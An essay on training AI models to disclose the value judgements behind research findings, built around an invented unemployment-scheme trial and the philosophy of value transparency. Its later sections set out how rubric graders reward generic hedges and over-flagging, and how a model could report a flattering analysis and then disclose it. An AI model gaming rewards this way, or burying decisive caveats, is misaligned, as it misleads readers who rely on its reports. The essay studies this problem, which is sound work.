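# Boilerplate caveats and over-flagging when AI models are trained to disclose value judgements

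## Value judgements in research findings and the proposal to flag them

Most research findings rest partly on choices that the evidence does not settle, such as who counts as unemployed or how much certainty is enough. These choices often depend on a view of what is good, important or acceptable, and a choice that does is a value commitment. Scholars have argued for centuries over whether science could or should do without value commitments. The question has recently become a practical one for AI, because AI systems now make these choices too. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes AI agents that carry out studies with human participants from start to finish. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists systems that search the literature, run their own programs, operate laboratory instruments and revise their plans when results come in, and it warns that they "will not be neutral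 instruments".

One proposed response is to train AI models to flag their value judgements by stating them in or beside the finding. But a model can learn to produce flags that aren't useful. It may attach the same vague caveat to everything it writes, or list so many assumptions that readers miss the one that mattered.

### An invented trial

In an invented example, a scheme moves 1,000 unemployed people into part-time work, and an AI system analyses the trial. It reports that the scheme "improved well-being" by 0.20 standard deviations (p = 0.004). A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread, and a gain of 0.20 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. The p-value means that if the scheme had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about four times in a thousand. The system made six choices in producing that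 sentence about well-being.

| | What the system did | The alternative | Result under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Measured well-being by life satisfaction | Measure daily mood | −0.10 |
| B | Counted everyone's gain equally | Give extra weight to the worst off | +0.12 |
| C | Used a 5% significance threshold | Use 1% | Still passes |
| D | Left out people who dropped out | Include them | +0.17 |
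| E | Assumed that well-being matters | Assume that it does not | The trial loses its point |
| F | Did not count carers as unemployed | Count them | +0.18 |

A minister reading the report wants to know whether the scheme did people good. The alternatives to B, D and F would shrink the measured effect without changing its direction, and the alternatives to C and E would leave it unchanged. The alternative to A would reverse the direction, because participants judged their lives to be going better while their daily mood got worse. Reasonable people disagree about which of those two things well-being is, so A is a decisive choice, meaning a reasonably disputed value commitment whose alternative would change the conclusion.

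### How values get into a finding

A and F both enter through the choice of words. "Well-being" and "unemployed" each carry a value judgement, though they look like labels for things one can simply count. Philosophers call such words thick concepts, because they describe and evaluate at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of "courageous", which praises a person and also describes her as willing to face risk. "Good" is a thin concept because it evaluates but describes almost nothing. The term "thick concept" goes back to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* records a long dispute over how closely the description and the evaluation are connected. Philippa Foot thought that if an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect, it follows that the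 act is rude, which is a condemnation. Her critics tried the same inference with "lewd". Many people will agree that something is an overt sexual display without condemning it, so the evaluation does not seem to follow from the description.

Researchers can't simply write in neutral words and leave the value judgements to others, because the descriptive and evaluative parts of some words don't separate cleanly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* reports John Dupré's view that a neutral translation is often available but always loses something, because the human interests reflected in the original word were the reason anyone wanted the result. The charge of the electron involves no such interests. But "unemployed" means, roughly, out of work against one's will, and a survey can't settle by itself whether that describes a woman who stays at home to nurse her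 father.

Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls findings of this type mixed claims. A mixed claim states an empirical relation, causal or statistical, and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgement ("prudential" meaning a judgement about what is good for the person herself). She notes that psychologists work with three conceptions of well-being: a favourable balance of positive over negative emotion, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and flourishing, which combines competence, relationships, achievement and meaning. Each conception rules out certain discoveries before researchers collect any data. Researchers who use a life-satisfaction questionnaire cannot discover that a constant complainer is doing well, and those who measure only feelings cannot discover this of a tortured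 artist, however warmly she endorses her own life. Researchers can adopt such a judgement without thinking about it, because it is built into the standard questionnaire of their field.

Alexandrova cites a real counterpart to Choice A, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's 2010 paper "High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being." Whether economic growth makes people better off then depends on whether one measures life evaluation or emotional well-being.

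In her account, two dangers follow. Imposition occurs when scientists base their measure on a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Inattention occurs when scientists don't notice that they hold a view. As an example of inattention, she reports that a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

C and D have a different source. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers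 now call this inductive risk. The customary 5% threshold is an example, since it allows one false alarm in every twenty tests where there is nothing to find. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary values. In the invented trial, a false alarm means paying for a useless scheme, while a miss means cancelling one that would have helped. Someone who is more worried about a false alarm will want a stricter test.

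Rudner argued that a scientist who only reports a probability and lets others decide is still accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. This argument is neat but perhaps too quick, since accepting that hypothesis usually has much smaller consequences. Heather Douglas made a better objection when she pointed out that scientists risk error long before the final verdict. In experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous, and anyone who classified the doubtful ones was also deciding which mistake to risk. Choice D involves a similar decision, because if the people for whom the scheme went badly were the most likely to leave, dropping those who left makes the scheme look better than it was. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, adds that scientists cannot realistically hand all these earlier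 choices to policy makers, because there are too many of them.

Elliott also considers whether scientists could, as a last resort, avoid value judgements by hedging until nothing they say could be wrong. A scientist might write that data provide evidence that a chemical "might possibly be carcinogenic". Elliott objects that a policy maker can do very little with such a sentence. The more scientists hedge a claim to avoid value judgements, the less useful it becomes, and deciding how much to hedge is itself value-laden.

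That leaves B and E. B is a judgement of fairness about how much weight to give different people's gains. E is also a value commitment, but Rudner thought this kind too weak to support an argument, because one can always say that having a science at all "involves" a value judgement, and we learn nothing from that about how any particular piece of science was done.

### Three rules, and a dispute about them

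Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science, and she proposes three rules for using them. The first is that researchers should uncover the value presuppositions in their methods and measures. Sometimes this takes one sentence in the Methods section, such as a statement that the study takes well-being to be a favourable ratio of positive to negative emotions. It takes much more work when the assumption is hidden in a formal model. Researchers should also acknowledge that alternatives exist, and that people who prefer them disagree about values, not just about which measure is more convenient.

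Second, the researcher checks whether the finding holds despite disagreement about those presuppositions. If it holds on every serious conception of well-being, the researcher has what Alexandrova calls objectivity "on the cheap" and can stop. The invented finding passes this check for B and F but fails it for A.

Her third rule is to consult the parties concerned when the finding does not hold up. Her model is the inquiry that the UK Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012, which published its candidate measures of national well-being and asked the public whether they gave a complete picture. She would also convene deliberative polls, in which scholars, the researchers doing the measuring, policy users and a sample of the people affected debate the options. She concedes that these polls are expensive and may not work. An AI system writing a report overnight cannot convene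 one, but it can follow the first two rules and tell readers that there is something to deliberate about.

Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, argues that mixed claims are not a special kind of value-ladenness and doubts that they need a new theory. On his view, researchers who study life satisfaction rather than mood are choosing which phenomenon to study, and philosophers have long accepted that values set research agendas. He also argues that scientists can restate a mixed claim as a conditional without losing anything, as in "if we operationalise well-being as life satisfaction, then the scheme improved it." Readers can accept that sentence whatever they think well-being is.

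Alexandrova had anticipated the conditional and objected that it pushes the value judgement back a step, because someone still has to choose which "if" to investigate. There are too many theories of well-being to try them all (she mentions one based on knowledge of God), and evaluative questions arise even in the details of the protocol. She adds that scientists learn about values by learning facts. Developmental psychologists came to think attachment crucial to children's well-being because they knew what institutions had done to orphans, and a rule that scientists must stick to facts would waste such knowledge. Peters answers that a scientist may pick a definition merely because nobody has yet explored it, and that philosophers or elected decision-makers who ignored what the psychologists had learned would be doing their own jobs badly. Elliott sides with Alexandrova on the main point,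 arguing that even if an economist defines gross domestic product with perfect care, the decision to report it instead of the UN's Human Development Index is still value-laden.

Peters seems right about inattention, since anyone who reads the conditional can see that it depends on a definition. He is less convincing about imposition. Suppose the system prints only the life-satisfaction conditional. The statement is true, but the minister funds the scheme based on a conception she never chose and might have rejected, because the system left out the other conditional, which gives −0.10. The two philosophers are closer on flagging than they seem. Both want the definition stated openly, and Peters grants that scientists and science communicators still often fail to do this.

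### Why train a model to flag, and how training by reward works

Human researchers could be asked to follow the same rules, but one reason to train AI models to follow them is the volume of studies a model can produce. *Closing the empirical loop* raises the prospect of thousands of studies generated rapidly, lists automated *p*-hacking (trying analyses until one comes out significant) among the possible misuses, and calls transparency standards essential. Choices A, B, D and F alone allow sixteen versions of the invented analysis, and a model can run all of them in minutes and report the most flattering one.

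*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that people should direct research even if an AI understands human values perfectly, because even a correct choice by the AI would bypass the deliberation through which a community works out what it cares about. The paper would still allow AI to make many routine choices. Together, these points suggest that readers need to see some of a system's value commitments but not others, though philosophers disagree about which.

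A model may not flag its value judgements unprompted. A commentator at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published part of a conversation about health-insurance rules in which Claude, Anthropic's model, had described a stricter regulation as a "value-add". When the user objected, Claude restated the point: the rule extends certain coverage obligations to small-group plans, which is a gain for some people and a compelled purchase for others. Claude attributed its wording to the literature it had learned from, which mostly uses the vocabulary of those who benefit. That is plausible, but a model's account of its own workings is poor evidence of the cause, and one exchange with a critic of regulation doesn't show how often this happens. It does show a thick term passing for description until a reader who already suspected it complained, which most readers will not do.

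The proposal is therefore to train models to flag value judgements, using reinforcement learning. The model receives a task, such as a dataset and a request for a report, and produces an output. A grader, which may be a person or another model, scores it. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable and outputs like the low-scoring ones less probable. In one common version, the model writes several drafts for the same task and the algorithm compares each score with the average. If four drafts score 2, 3, 3 and 8, the average is 4, so the algorithm makes the last draft more probable with a weight of 4, the first less probable with a weight of 2, and the middle two less probable with a weight of 1 each. Over many thousands of tasks, the model learns to reproduce whatever the high-scoring drafts had in common.

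That calculation uses only the score. If the grader awards points for sentences containing the words "value judgement", the algorithm makes the model more likely to write them, whether or not readers learn anything from them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly warns that in automated science, gaming its objectives may be more efficient for an optimiser than doing the research honestly. That warning is about research results, and applying it to flags is an inference. No published experiment appears to have trained a model specifically to flag value commitments, so the case for and against doing so currently relies on evidence from related work.

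### Four flags for one report

Here is what the system might attach to its finding about the part-time work scheme. The first candidate is a generic hedge, a caveat that would be equally true of almost any study:

> As with all research, these results depend on assumptions and value judgements, and readers should interpret them with caution.

The second lists everything:

> This analysis measures well-being by life satisfaction, gives each participant's gain equal weight, uses a 5% significance threshold, excludes participants who dropped out, assumes that well-being matters, and does not count carers as unemployed.

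Choice A is in there, in first place even, with the same weight as the assumption that well-being matters. This is over-flagging: so many trivial or undisputed commitments that the flags stop helping the reader. The third candidate appears on page 14, under Measures:

> We operationalised well-being with a standard life-satisfaction item, following common practice; Appendix C reports secondary measures of affect.

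This is a buried flag. It mentions the decisive choice truthfully, in a place and a wording that hide its importance, and a minister would have to know that "affect" means mood, and then go and find Appendix C, to learn that the sign flips. The fourth stands directly under the headline result:

> We counted people as better off if they were more satisfied with their lives. If we had used their daily mood instead, we would have found that the scheme left them slightly worse off (−0.10).

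The last flag gives a minister who thinks day-to-day feelings are what matter a reason to hesitate. A minister who disagrees can still go ahead, knowing what she has set aside. All four flags are true, so a grader that checked only for truth would not score the last one higher.

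## Which value judgements a reader needs to be told

Calling the fourth flag the best assumes that readers need to be told about some value judgements but not others. Philosophers of science have argued over this under the name of value transparency. Some want scientists to be as open as possible about the values behind their work, while others think such openness is useless to most readers or even harmful. Their arguments concern human scientists, so applying them to an AI system's flags is an inference.

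### Too many choices to follow

In *Democratic Values*, Schroeder asks when a non-expert can reasonably act on a scientific result, and he thinks that transparency about the scientist's values usually fails to make this possible. He argues that learning about those values helps the non-expert only if she can work out how they affected the result, which requires knowing what else the scientist could have chosen and what difference it would have made. Sometimes she can do this. If a researcher counts non-consensual kissing as sexual assault rather than as the broader "sexual misconduct", anyone can understand the choice, think of the alternative and, if the statistics are simple, see roughly how the total would change.

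Much research is harder to follow. Schroeder's main example is the Global Burden of Disease Study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each illness. Its 1996 report put psychiatric conditions at almost 11% of the total and listed this first among its startling observations. Two value commitments produced much of that figure. The researchers discounted the future, counting a year of health lost decades from now for less than a year lost soon. They also gave more weight to years lost in the middle of life than in infancy or old age. Both choices raise the share of conditions that disable adults soon after onset, as depression often does. Without them, the psychiatric share falls from 10.5% to 5.6%.

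Schroeder counts more than ten value choices that made a non-trivial difference to the study. A lay reader could not work out how they interact, even if someone explained each one to her. (Ten choices with two options each allow 1,024 versions of the study.) If the public can't trace the effect of the values, he writes, "transparency doesn't amount to much more than a warning", and a warning is often a reason for distrust. He sees a parallel in medicine, where more journals and medical schools now ban serious conflicts of interest because disclosing them did little to help readers interpret a study.

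This is a good argument against the long list and against the generic hedge, which only warns. It is weaker against a selective flag, as Schroeder's own example shows. A health minister could learn a lot from the sentence "The psychiatric share would be 5.6% if we did not discount the future or weight years by age," and she could use it without understanding the other choices. It wouldn't tell her everything, since Schroeder mentions a further choice, attributing all suicides to depression, whose effect he doesn't know. But the researchers had already done this calculation. They printed it more than 250 pages into their report and, according to Schroeder, never qualified the headline. Readers missed the point because of where it was printed, not because it was too hard for them.

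### Readers who expect science to have no values

John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, goes further than Schroeder and argues from the case of climate science that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. One of his reasons, as Metzen summarises it in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, is that many people hold a "false folk philosophy of science", including the belief that good science is free of values. People who believe this will conclude that scientists did something wrong if they hear that values influenced a finding, even when the influence was legitimate. John's example of the danger is Climategate, in which sceptics used leaked emails from the University of East Anglia to accuse climate scientists of fraud, though others blame the damage on too little openness. In place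 of transparency, John proposes that scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", a phrase modelled on wishful thinking.

*Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness increases trust when the news is good and decreases it when the news is bad, so the best way to raise trust would be to have only good news, which might require lying. The paper treats this as a problem and proposes to solve it by teaching people that science is fallible.

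Moore (2018), replying to John, recalls a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared suicides, without good evidence. Moore argues that experts often distrust lay people, and that this matters at least as much as lay people's distrust of experts. Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, calls John an epistemic paternalist, meaning someone who would manage what other people know for their own good. The label seems fair, but it doesn't refute him. If the folk philosophy is as common as John thinks, some readers will reject a sound finding because it comes with an honest disclosure of a value judgement, and some of them will be worse off.

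### Intemann's tempered norm

Kristen Intemann, whose 2024 defence of transparency Metzen also discusses, has a reply to both Schroeder and John. She distinguishes trust from warranted trust, which people have in an expert when they have good reasons to think her competent, reliable, honest and well disposed towards the people her work affects. An expert can give people reasons of all these kinds by being open about her values. For example, an economist who says that economics alone can't settle how to measure well-being shows that she knows the limits of her competence. She also invites correction, tells the truth about how she reached her result, and respects the right of readers with other values to make up their own minds.

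This distinction answers most of John's argument. Someone who stops trusting a study because she thinks science must be value-free does so for a bad reason. John has therefore shown that openness can reduce trust, but not that it reduces warranted trust. Intemann would correct the false belief, because hiding the values leaves it free to cause problems elsewhere. Some climate sceptics, for instance, treat climate models as hypotheses that a few bad short-term predictions can refute. They distrust the modellers because they misunderstand what the models are for, and hiding values would not correct that misunderstanding.

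Concealing value judgements can also damage trust when people notice them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many noticed that official recommendations put public health ahead of their livelihoods or their children's schooling. Those who believed that science contains no values then had some reason to suspect a hidden agenda. John can answer that correcting a whole population's beliefs takes years and that climate policy can't wait. Intemann accepts that openness may reduce trust in the short run, but expects concealment to reduce it more in the long run.

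Intemann replies to Schroeder that transparency never meant telling people everything. Doctors have a duty to tell patients the truth, but a doctor who told a patient everything about her condition would overwhelm her. Intemann asks scientists to disclose the assumptions that might reasonably make a foreseeable difference to how lay people assess the science, or to what they decide to do or support. In a report on a toxic substance, the scientists should say whether they worried more about missing a danger or about overregulating, but they need not list every decision that worry affected. She also wants them to anticipate where people could reasonably disagree with their values.

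"Foreseeable" limits the duty to what scientists could anticipate, and Intemann admits that they often don't notice their own value judgements. "Reasonably" matters because otherwise any reader could demand a flag by saying she would change her mind for a silly reason. Intemann says that how much more to disclose depends on the audience and the context. That may be enough guidance for a thoughtful scientist, but a grader who has to score one flag higher than another needs more.

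### Whether disclosure costs trust

Intemann and John disagree partly about facts, and two experiments provide relevant evidence. Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated an online experiment that Kevin Elliott and colleagues published in 2017. Participants read about a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence, and saw the final slide of Spence's talk on bisphenol A, a chemical found in many consumer products. On the slide, Spence declared that economic growth should be a top national priority, declared that public health should be, or declared neither. Spence then concluded either that the chemical harms people or that it doesn't. Each participant saw one of the six resulting versions and rated Spence's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 on a series of word pairs, such as competent–incompetent.

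Hicks and Lobato reanalysed data from 498 of the 2017 participants and found that Spence scored 0.52 points lower when declaring a priority than when not declaring one, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from −0.78 to −0.26. Among their own 988 participants, the score was only 0.12 points lower, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. The replication therefore found no evidence of a penalty for disclosure, though it can't exclude one of about a quarter of a point.

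The two intervals barely overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Hicks and Lobato suggest that the pandemic had made people used to scientists talking about the importance of public health. Hicks and Lobato also recruited through a different website and used a different rating scale, and either change could have contributed to the gap.

The slide's content mattered much more than disclosure itself. Spence scored a full point lower after concluding that the chemical was harmless. Among participants who saw a declared priority, Spence scored about 0.6 points higher when that priority was public health than when it was economic growth. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they found no clear evidence that sharing the participant's own priority helped Spence. All the participants were American adults, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by 574 to 248. The controversy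 over bisphenol A also gets little public attention. Hicks and Lobato think that the effect of disclosure probably depends on context, and that John could still be right about the climate.

Neither experiment tested anything like the fourth flag. Participants could learn something about Spence's politics from "Economic growth should be a top national priority", but not which decision in the research that view had influenced, or what the slide would have concluded otherwise. The statement is close to what Schroeder calls a warning. A flag that gives the alternative result might reduce trust more or less than that statement did, and these data aren't enough to determine which.

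Trust is also a flawed measure, because a useful flag can lower it. A minister who thinks daily mood is what counts should stop relying on the claim that the scheme "improved well-being" when she learns that mood fell by 0.10. Training a model to maximise readers' trust would therefore train it not to tell her about the fall.

### Three different demands

Metzen separates three demands that people make when they call for transparency. Mere transparency requires experts only to make information available. Publicity requires them to explain it so that a particular audience can understand and assess it. Accountability also requires them to respond to criticism, and sometimes to face sanctions. She points out that arguments for openness often depend on more than mere transparency, because a lay reader who learns that a value played some role usually can't tell whether that role was proper.

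All three can backfire. Mere transparency can make honest experts look compromised, and it can make them less honest. Psychologists and economists describe "moral licensing", in which advisers who have disclosed an interest feel freer to give biased advice because they have warned the client. They also describe advisers who exaggerate because they expect the client to discount what they say. Publicity takes a lot of effort from experts and attention from readers. It can also distort the work. Metzen adapts an argument by C. Thi Nguyen that experts who must justify themselves to outsiders may invent reasons that outsiders can follow, or make only decisions for which such reasons exist. Accountability can give hostile critics an opening, and scientists who expect intimidation may understate their claims.

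In the invented trial, the note on page 14 provides only transparency, while the sentence under the headline provides publicity. If a minister could object to the measure and get an answer from the system, she would have a modest kind of accountability. It is unknown whether training would make a model behave like the advisers who feel licensed by their own disclosures, but it plausibly could. If a grader awards points for disclosing a choice and deducts none for making it, a model can earn points by picking the flattering measure and then admitting it. Training also raises a version of Nguyen's worry. Lay graders can follow a flag about carers more easily than one about a statistical adjustment, so rewarding flags they understand may teach the model to flag the choice about carers even when the adjustment mattered more.

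### What a flag can carry

Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, doubts that scientists could hand over their values even if they wanted to. On his account, a value is a precise weighting of how much worse one outcome is than another, across all the possible consequences of a decision. A statement like "Health matters" is too vague to guide a decision. Scientists may be unaware of these weightings, and their decisions combine them with beliefs about the evidence in ways that nobody can fully separate. He concludes that values can't be "packaged for transfer" between scientists and policymakers.

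His example is a model of what a minimum price for alcohol would do in South Africa. The modellers divided drinkers into five wealth groups. With ten groups, they could have seen whether the policy moved money from the poorest tenth to the next poorest. Someone who thinks it terrible to impoverish the poorest people will want ten groups, while someone who cares more about the lives saved may prefer five, because the extra detail could distract governments from a good policy. Even the choice of how many groups to use can depend on how bad the modellers think such a transfer would be in thirty years, when they may expect fewer people to be poor.

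Winsberg accepts that scientists can at least report the decisions they made, but he thinks this helps very little. Suppose an expert tells a pedestrian she can cross the road before a truck arrives. He adds that he measured the truck's speed with an Acme detector, and that a Vandelay detector would have led him to the opposite conclusion. This tells her almost nothing. Even if he explains that Acme is the more cautious brand, it may still not be cautious enough for her. It would help her more to know how heavily he weighs her life against her getting to the other side.

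This objection is aimed at the kind of flag that looked best in the invented report, which also names a measure and says that the other measure would have reversed the result. The minister is better off than the pedestrian, though, because she knows what satisfaction and mood are and can have a view about which matters more. The pedestrian knows "Acme" and "Vandelay" only as names, so she can't tell what she would be choosing between. Winsberg's case shows that a flag must describe the choice in terms of something the reader can care about. "We used a 5% threshold" fails for the same reason as the flag naming the detectors, and a flag about the risk of paying for a useless scheme would be better.

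Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard have explored a different remedy, in which scientists involve the people affected in methodological decisions. An AI system could easily do some of this by asking the minister before the analysis whether she cares more about satisfaction or mood. Winsberg sees a difficulty here too, because somebody has to explain the options to her, and it isn't clear how to do that without presupposing some values.

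### A working standard

Together, these arguments suggest a standard that a grader could try to apply. An informative flag identifies a choice that is specific to the study, that the readers concerned disagree about, and that would change the conclusion if made differently. It also describes how the conclusion would change. The first requirement excludes caveats that fit any study, and the next two make Intemann's norm more definite. The last meets Schroeder's demand that readers be able to trace a value's effect. It also gives readers a little of what Elliott and Daniel McKaughan call backtracking, in which readers undo a value they reject and see what their own would have produced.

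The table applies the standard to the invented trial. The reader is the minister, and the conclusion is that the scheme raised well-being.

| Choice | Specific to this study? | Do readers differ? | Does the alternative change the conclusion? | Flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Life satisfaction, not mood | Yes | Yes | Yes: +0.20 becomes −0.10 | Yes |
| B. Equal weight for everyone's gain | Yes | Yes | No: +0.12 | No |
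| C. 5% threshold | No, a convention | Some do | No: still passes | No |
| D. Dropouts left out | Yes | Yes | No: +0.17 | No |
| E. Well-being matters | No | Hardly | Yes: the trial loses its point | No |
| F. Carers not counted | Yes | Yes | No: +0.18 | No |

A value judgement doesn't need a flag just because it changes the conclusion. E changes it, but no minister needs to be told that well-being matters. B, D and F are real disagreements about this study, but they belong in the methods section, where a specialist can find them.

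Only the last of the four candidate flags meets the standard. The generic hedge doesn't identify a choice. The long list includes A but no alternative, and the note on page 14 mentions the alternative but not its effect. Even the last flag would be of little use on page 14, because readers would be unlikely to notice it there. The system can write such a flag only if somebody measured mood and the system ran the other analysis.

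### Where the standard runs into trouble

The answers in the table depend on the reader. If the ministry funded only schemes with an effect of at least 0.15, giving extra weight to the worst off would put the scheme below that threshold, at 0.12, and B would need a flag as much as A does. An unemployed man deciding whether to join the scheme has different questions, and so does a researcher who wants to combine this trial with twenty others. Schroeder describes an unusually risk-averse gardener, Sally, who reads that a pesticide poses no health risk. He thinks that she should accept this as a basis for public policy, but that she can reasonably want a stricter test before using the pesticide in her own garden. A grader therefore needs to know who will read the report and what they have to decide.

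The South African model is an example of why "conclusion" should also be read broadly. Using ten wealth groups might have left the estimate of lives saved almost unchanged but revealed a burden on the poorest that would lead some ministers to reject the policy. Intemann's wording covers this case because she asks what people do as well as what they believe. A grader who checked only whether the main estimate changed would miss this case.

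Another weakness is that people rarely disagree about a value none of them has noticed. Metzen's example is the women's health movement, whose members, including researchers and doctors, exposed problematic assumptions in medical research and care. A grader who asked only the established experts of the time might have found no disagreement, and the standard would then have required no flag. AI systems could easily miss such values too, because a model that learned a field's methods from its literature will probably have learned its unexamined values as well. F may be a small example of this, since labour economists might see nothing to discuss in leaving carers out of the unemployed, while carers might see a great deal. "The readers concerned" should therefore include the people a study is about as well as those who paid for it.

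Somebody also has to decide which disagreements are reasonable. Schroeder faces a version of this problem because he wants scientists to base their headline results on democratic values, meaning those of the public or its representatives, and to present analyses based on other values as clearly labelled alternatives. He would identify democratic values through surveys or citizens' deliberations, then filter out illegitimate ones, such as racist values, and correct those that rest on false beliefs. *How to Not Secure Public Trust in Science* (Le Bihan 2023) objects that polarisation and marginalisation are obstacles to this approach. In a polarised society, each side may want to filter out the other's values, and a small group can lose every vote. Schroeder says that the most serious complaints come from people who are consistently outvoted.

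A society has to settle which view should prevail before it can choose a value for the headline, but a grader can flag a choice after establishing only that a good number of the people concerned hold another view and can give reasons for it. Schroeder allows that where opinion divides into two camps there may be two democratic values, and a survey can find such a division. Researchers could ask a few hundred citizens, and the participants in the trial, whether a person who is more satisfied but in a worse mood is better off. If the answers split, A should be flagged. Minority views still need protection, because a survey of the general public would include few full-time carers, and a grader who looked only at the totals would probably dismiss their objection to F.

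## Why graders that check for mentions produce generic hedges

To apply the standard in the previous section, a grader would have to find out what readers disagree about and how the result would change under the alternative. Checking whether a report mentions its value judgements takes much less work. Researchers already use similarly simple checks to train models on other open-ended tasks, and their results suggest how this training might affect the way models flag value judgements.

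### How a rubric becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as in many mathematics and coding problems. No program can check a medical explanation or a research report this way. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a common substitute, in which developers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for each task. A grader, usually another model, judges the response on each criterion, and the training algorithm uses the weighted share of satisfied criteria as the score.

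Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact version of the calculation. ("Reward hacking" means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.) Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*, positive if it describes something good and negative if it describes a fault. The grader sets *g* to 1 if the description fits the response and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

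$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The grader adds up the weights of the good things it found and the faults it didn't find, ignoring minus signs, and divides by the total weight to get a score between 0 and 1. In this study, the model wrote sixteen responses to each question for the algorithm to compare.

A response meets a presence criterion by containing something, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, and an absence criterion by avoiding a fault, such as inventing facts. A rubric can state an absence criterion as a fault with a negative weight or as a virtue ("contains no errors") with a positive weight, and the arithmetic is the same.

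### A rubric for the part-time work trial

Suppose a developer wants reports to flag their value commitments and writes a rubric with three presence criteria and one absence criterion. The model could respond with this paragraph:

> This analysis rests on value judgements, including judgements about how to measure well-being. Like all research, it has limitations, and readers should interpret its results with caution.

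It could also write the precise flag from the invented report, which gives the opposite result for daily mood (−0.10). The table scores both.

| Criterion | Weight | Boilerplate paragraph | Precise flag on Choice A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that the analysis involves value judgements | 3 | Yes: 3 points | Yes: 3 points |
| Mentions the well-being measure | 3 | Yes: 3 points | Yes: 3 points |
| Notes limits of the analysis | 3 | Yes: 3 points | No: 0 points |
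| Contains a sentence that would fit any study | −1 | Yes: 0 points | No: 1 point |
| **Reward** | | **9/10 = 0.9** | **7/10 = 0.7** |

The boilerplate scores higher than the precise flag even though the grader has made no mistake. The precise flag's score is also generous, because the flag never uses the words "value judgement". A grader that required an explicit admission would give it 0.4.

A model could score the full 1.0 by adding a limitation specific to this study to the precise flag, but it would have to learn something about the study to do so, while the boilerplate scores 0.9 on every study. Adding "This study has limitations." to the precise flag also raises its score from 0.7 to 0.9. With these presence weights, the precise flag would outscore the boilerplate only if the penalty for a generic sentence had a weight above 3.

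The effect on precise flags changes during training. Early on, four drafts might include two with a boilerplate paragraph (scored 0.9 each), one with a precise flag (0.7) and one with no flag (0.1, for avoiding the generic sentence). The precise flag scores above the average of 0.65, so the algorithm makes it slightly more probable. Once the model has learned the boilerplate, three of the four drafts might use it and one might have a precise flag. The precise flag now scores below the average of 0.85, so the algorithm makes it less probable. A developer who looked only at the early results might conclude that the rubric was teaching the model to write good flags.

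Generic hedges satisfy graders more easily when the same criterion recurs across tasks. *Rubric Dropout* notes that developers struggle to keep every criterion specific in a large dataset, so they reuse generic templates such as "uses clear language". "Admits that the analysis involves value judgements" could appear unchanged in the rubric for every study in a training set, and the same paragraph would satisfy it every time. The paper's remedy, one of several proposed for rubrics, is to score each task on a random selection of its criteria.

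### What rubrics did to medical answers

The invented rubric puts 90% of its weight on presence criteria, and real rubrics can be similar. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with 1.1% fitting neither group. They suggest, plausibly, that this is because a rubric writer can list the facts and warnings a good answer should include, but it is much harder to list all the ways an answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

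They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, once per subject with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used a reference panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) only to check the results. On a sample of answers from the untrained model, the stronger grader agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

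In the paper's most important comparison, the panel of models judged answers from the medical model trained with the stronger grader against those from the untrained model, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. (A table in the paper that excludes ties gives about 86% and 82%.)

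On the panel's scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, as one would expect from rewarding mentions, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall.

The panel judged without the rubric, but Mahmoud and colleagues did tell it to rate conciseness, to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions may explain some of the preference for the untrained model. They are sensible for judging medical advice, though, and all three panel members reported losses in correctness, conciseness and relevance.

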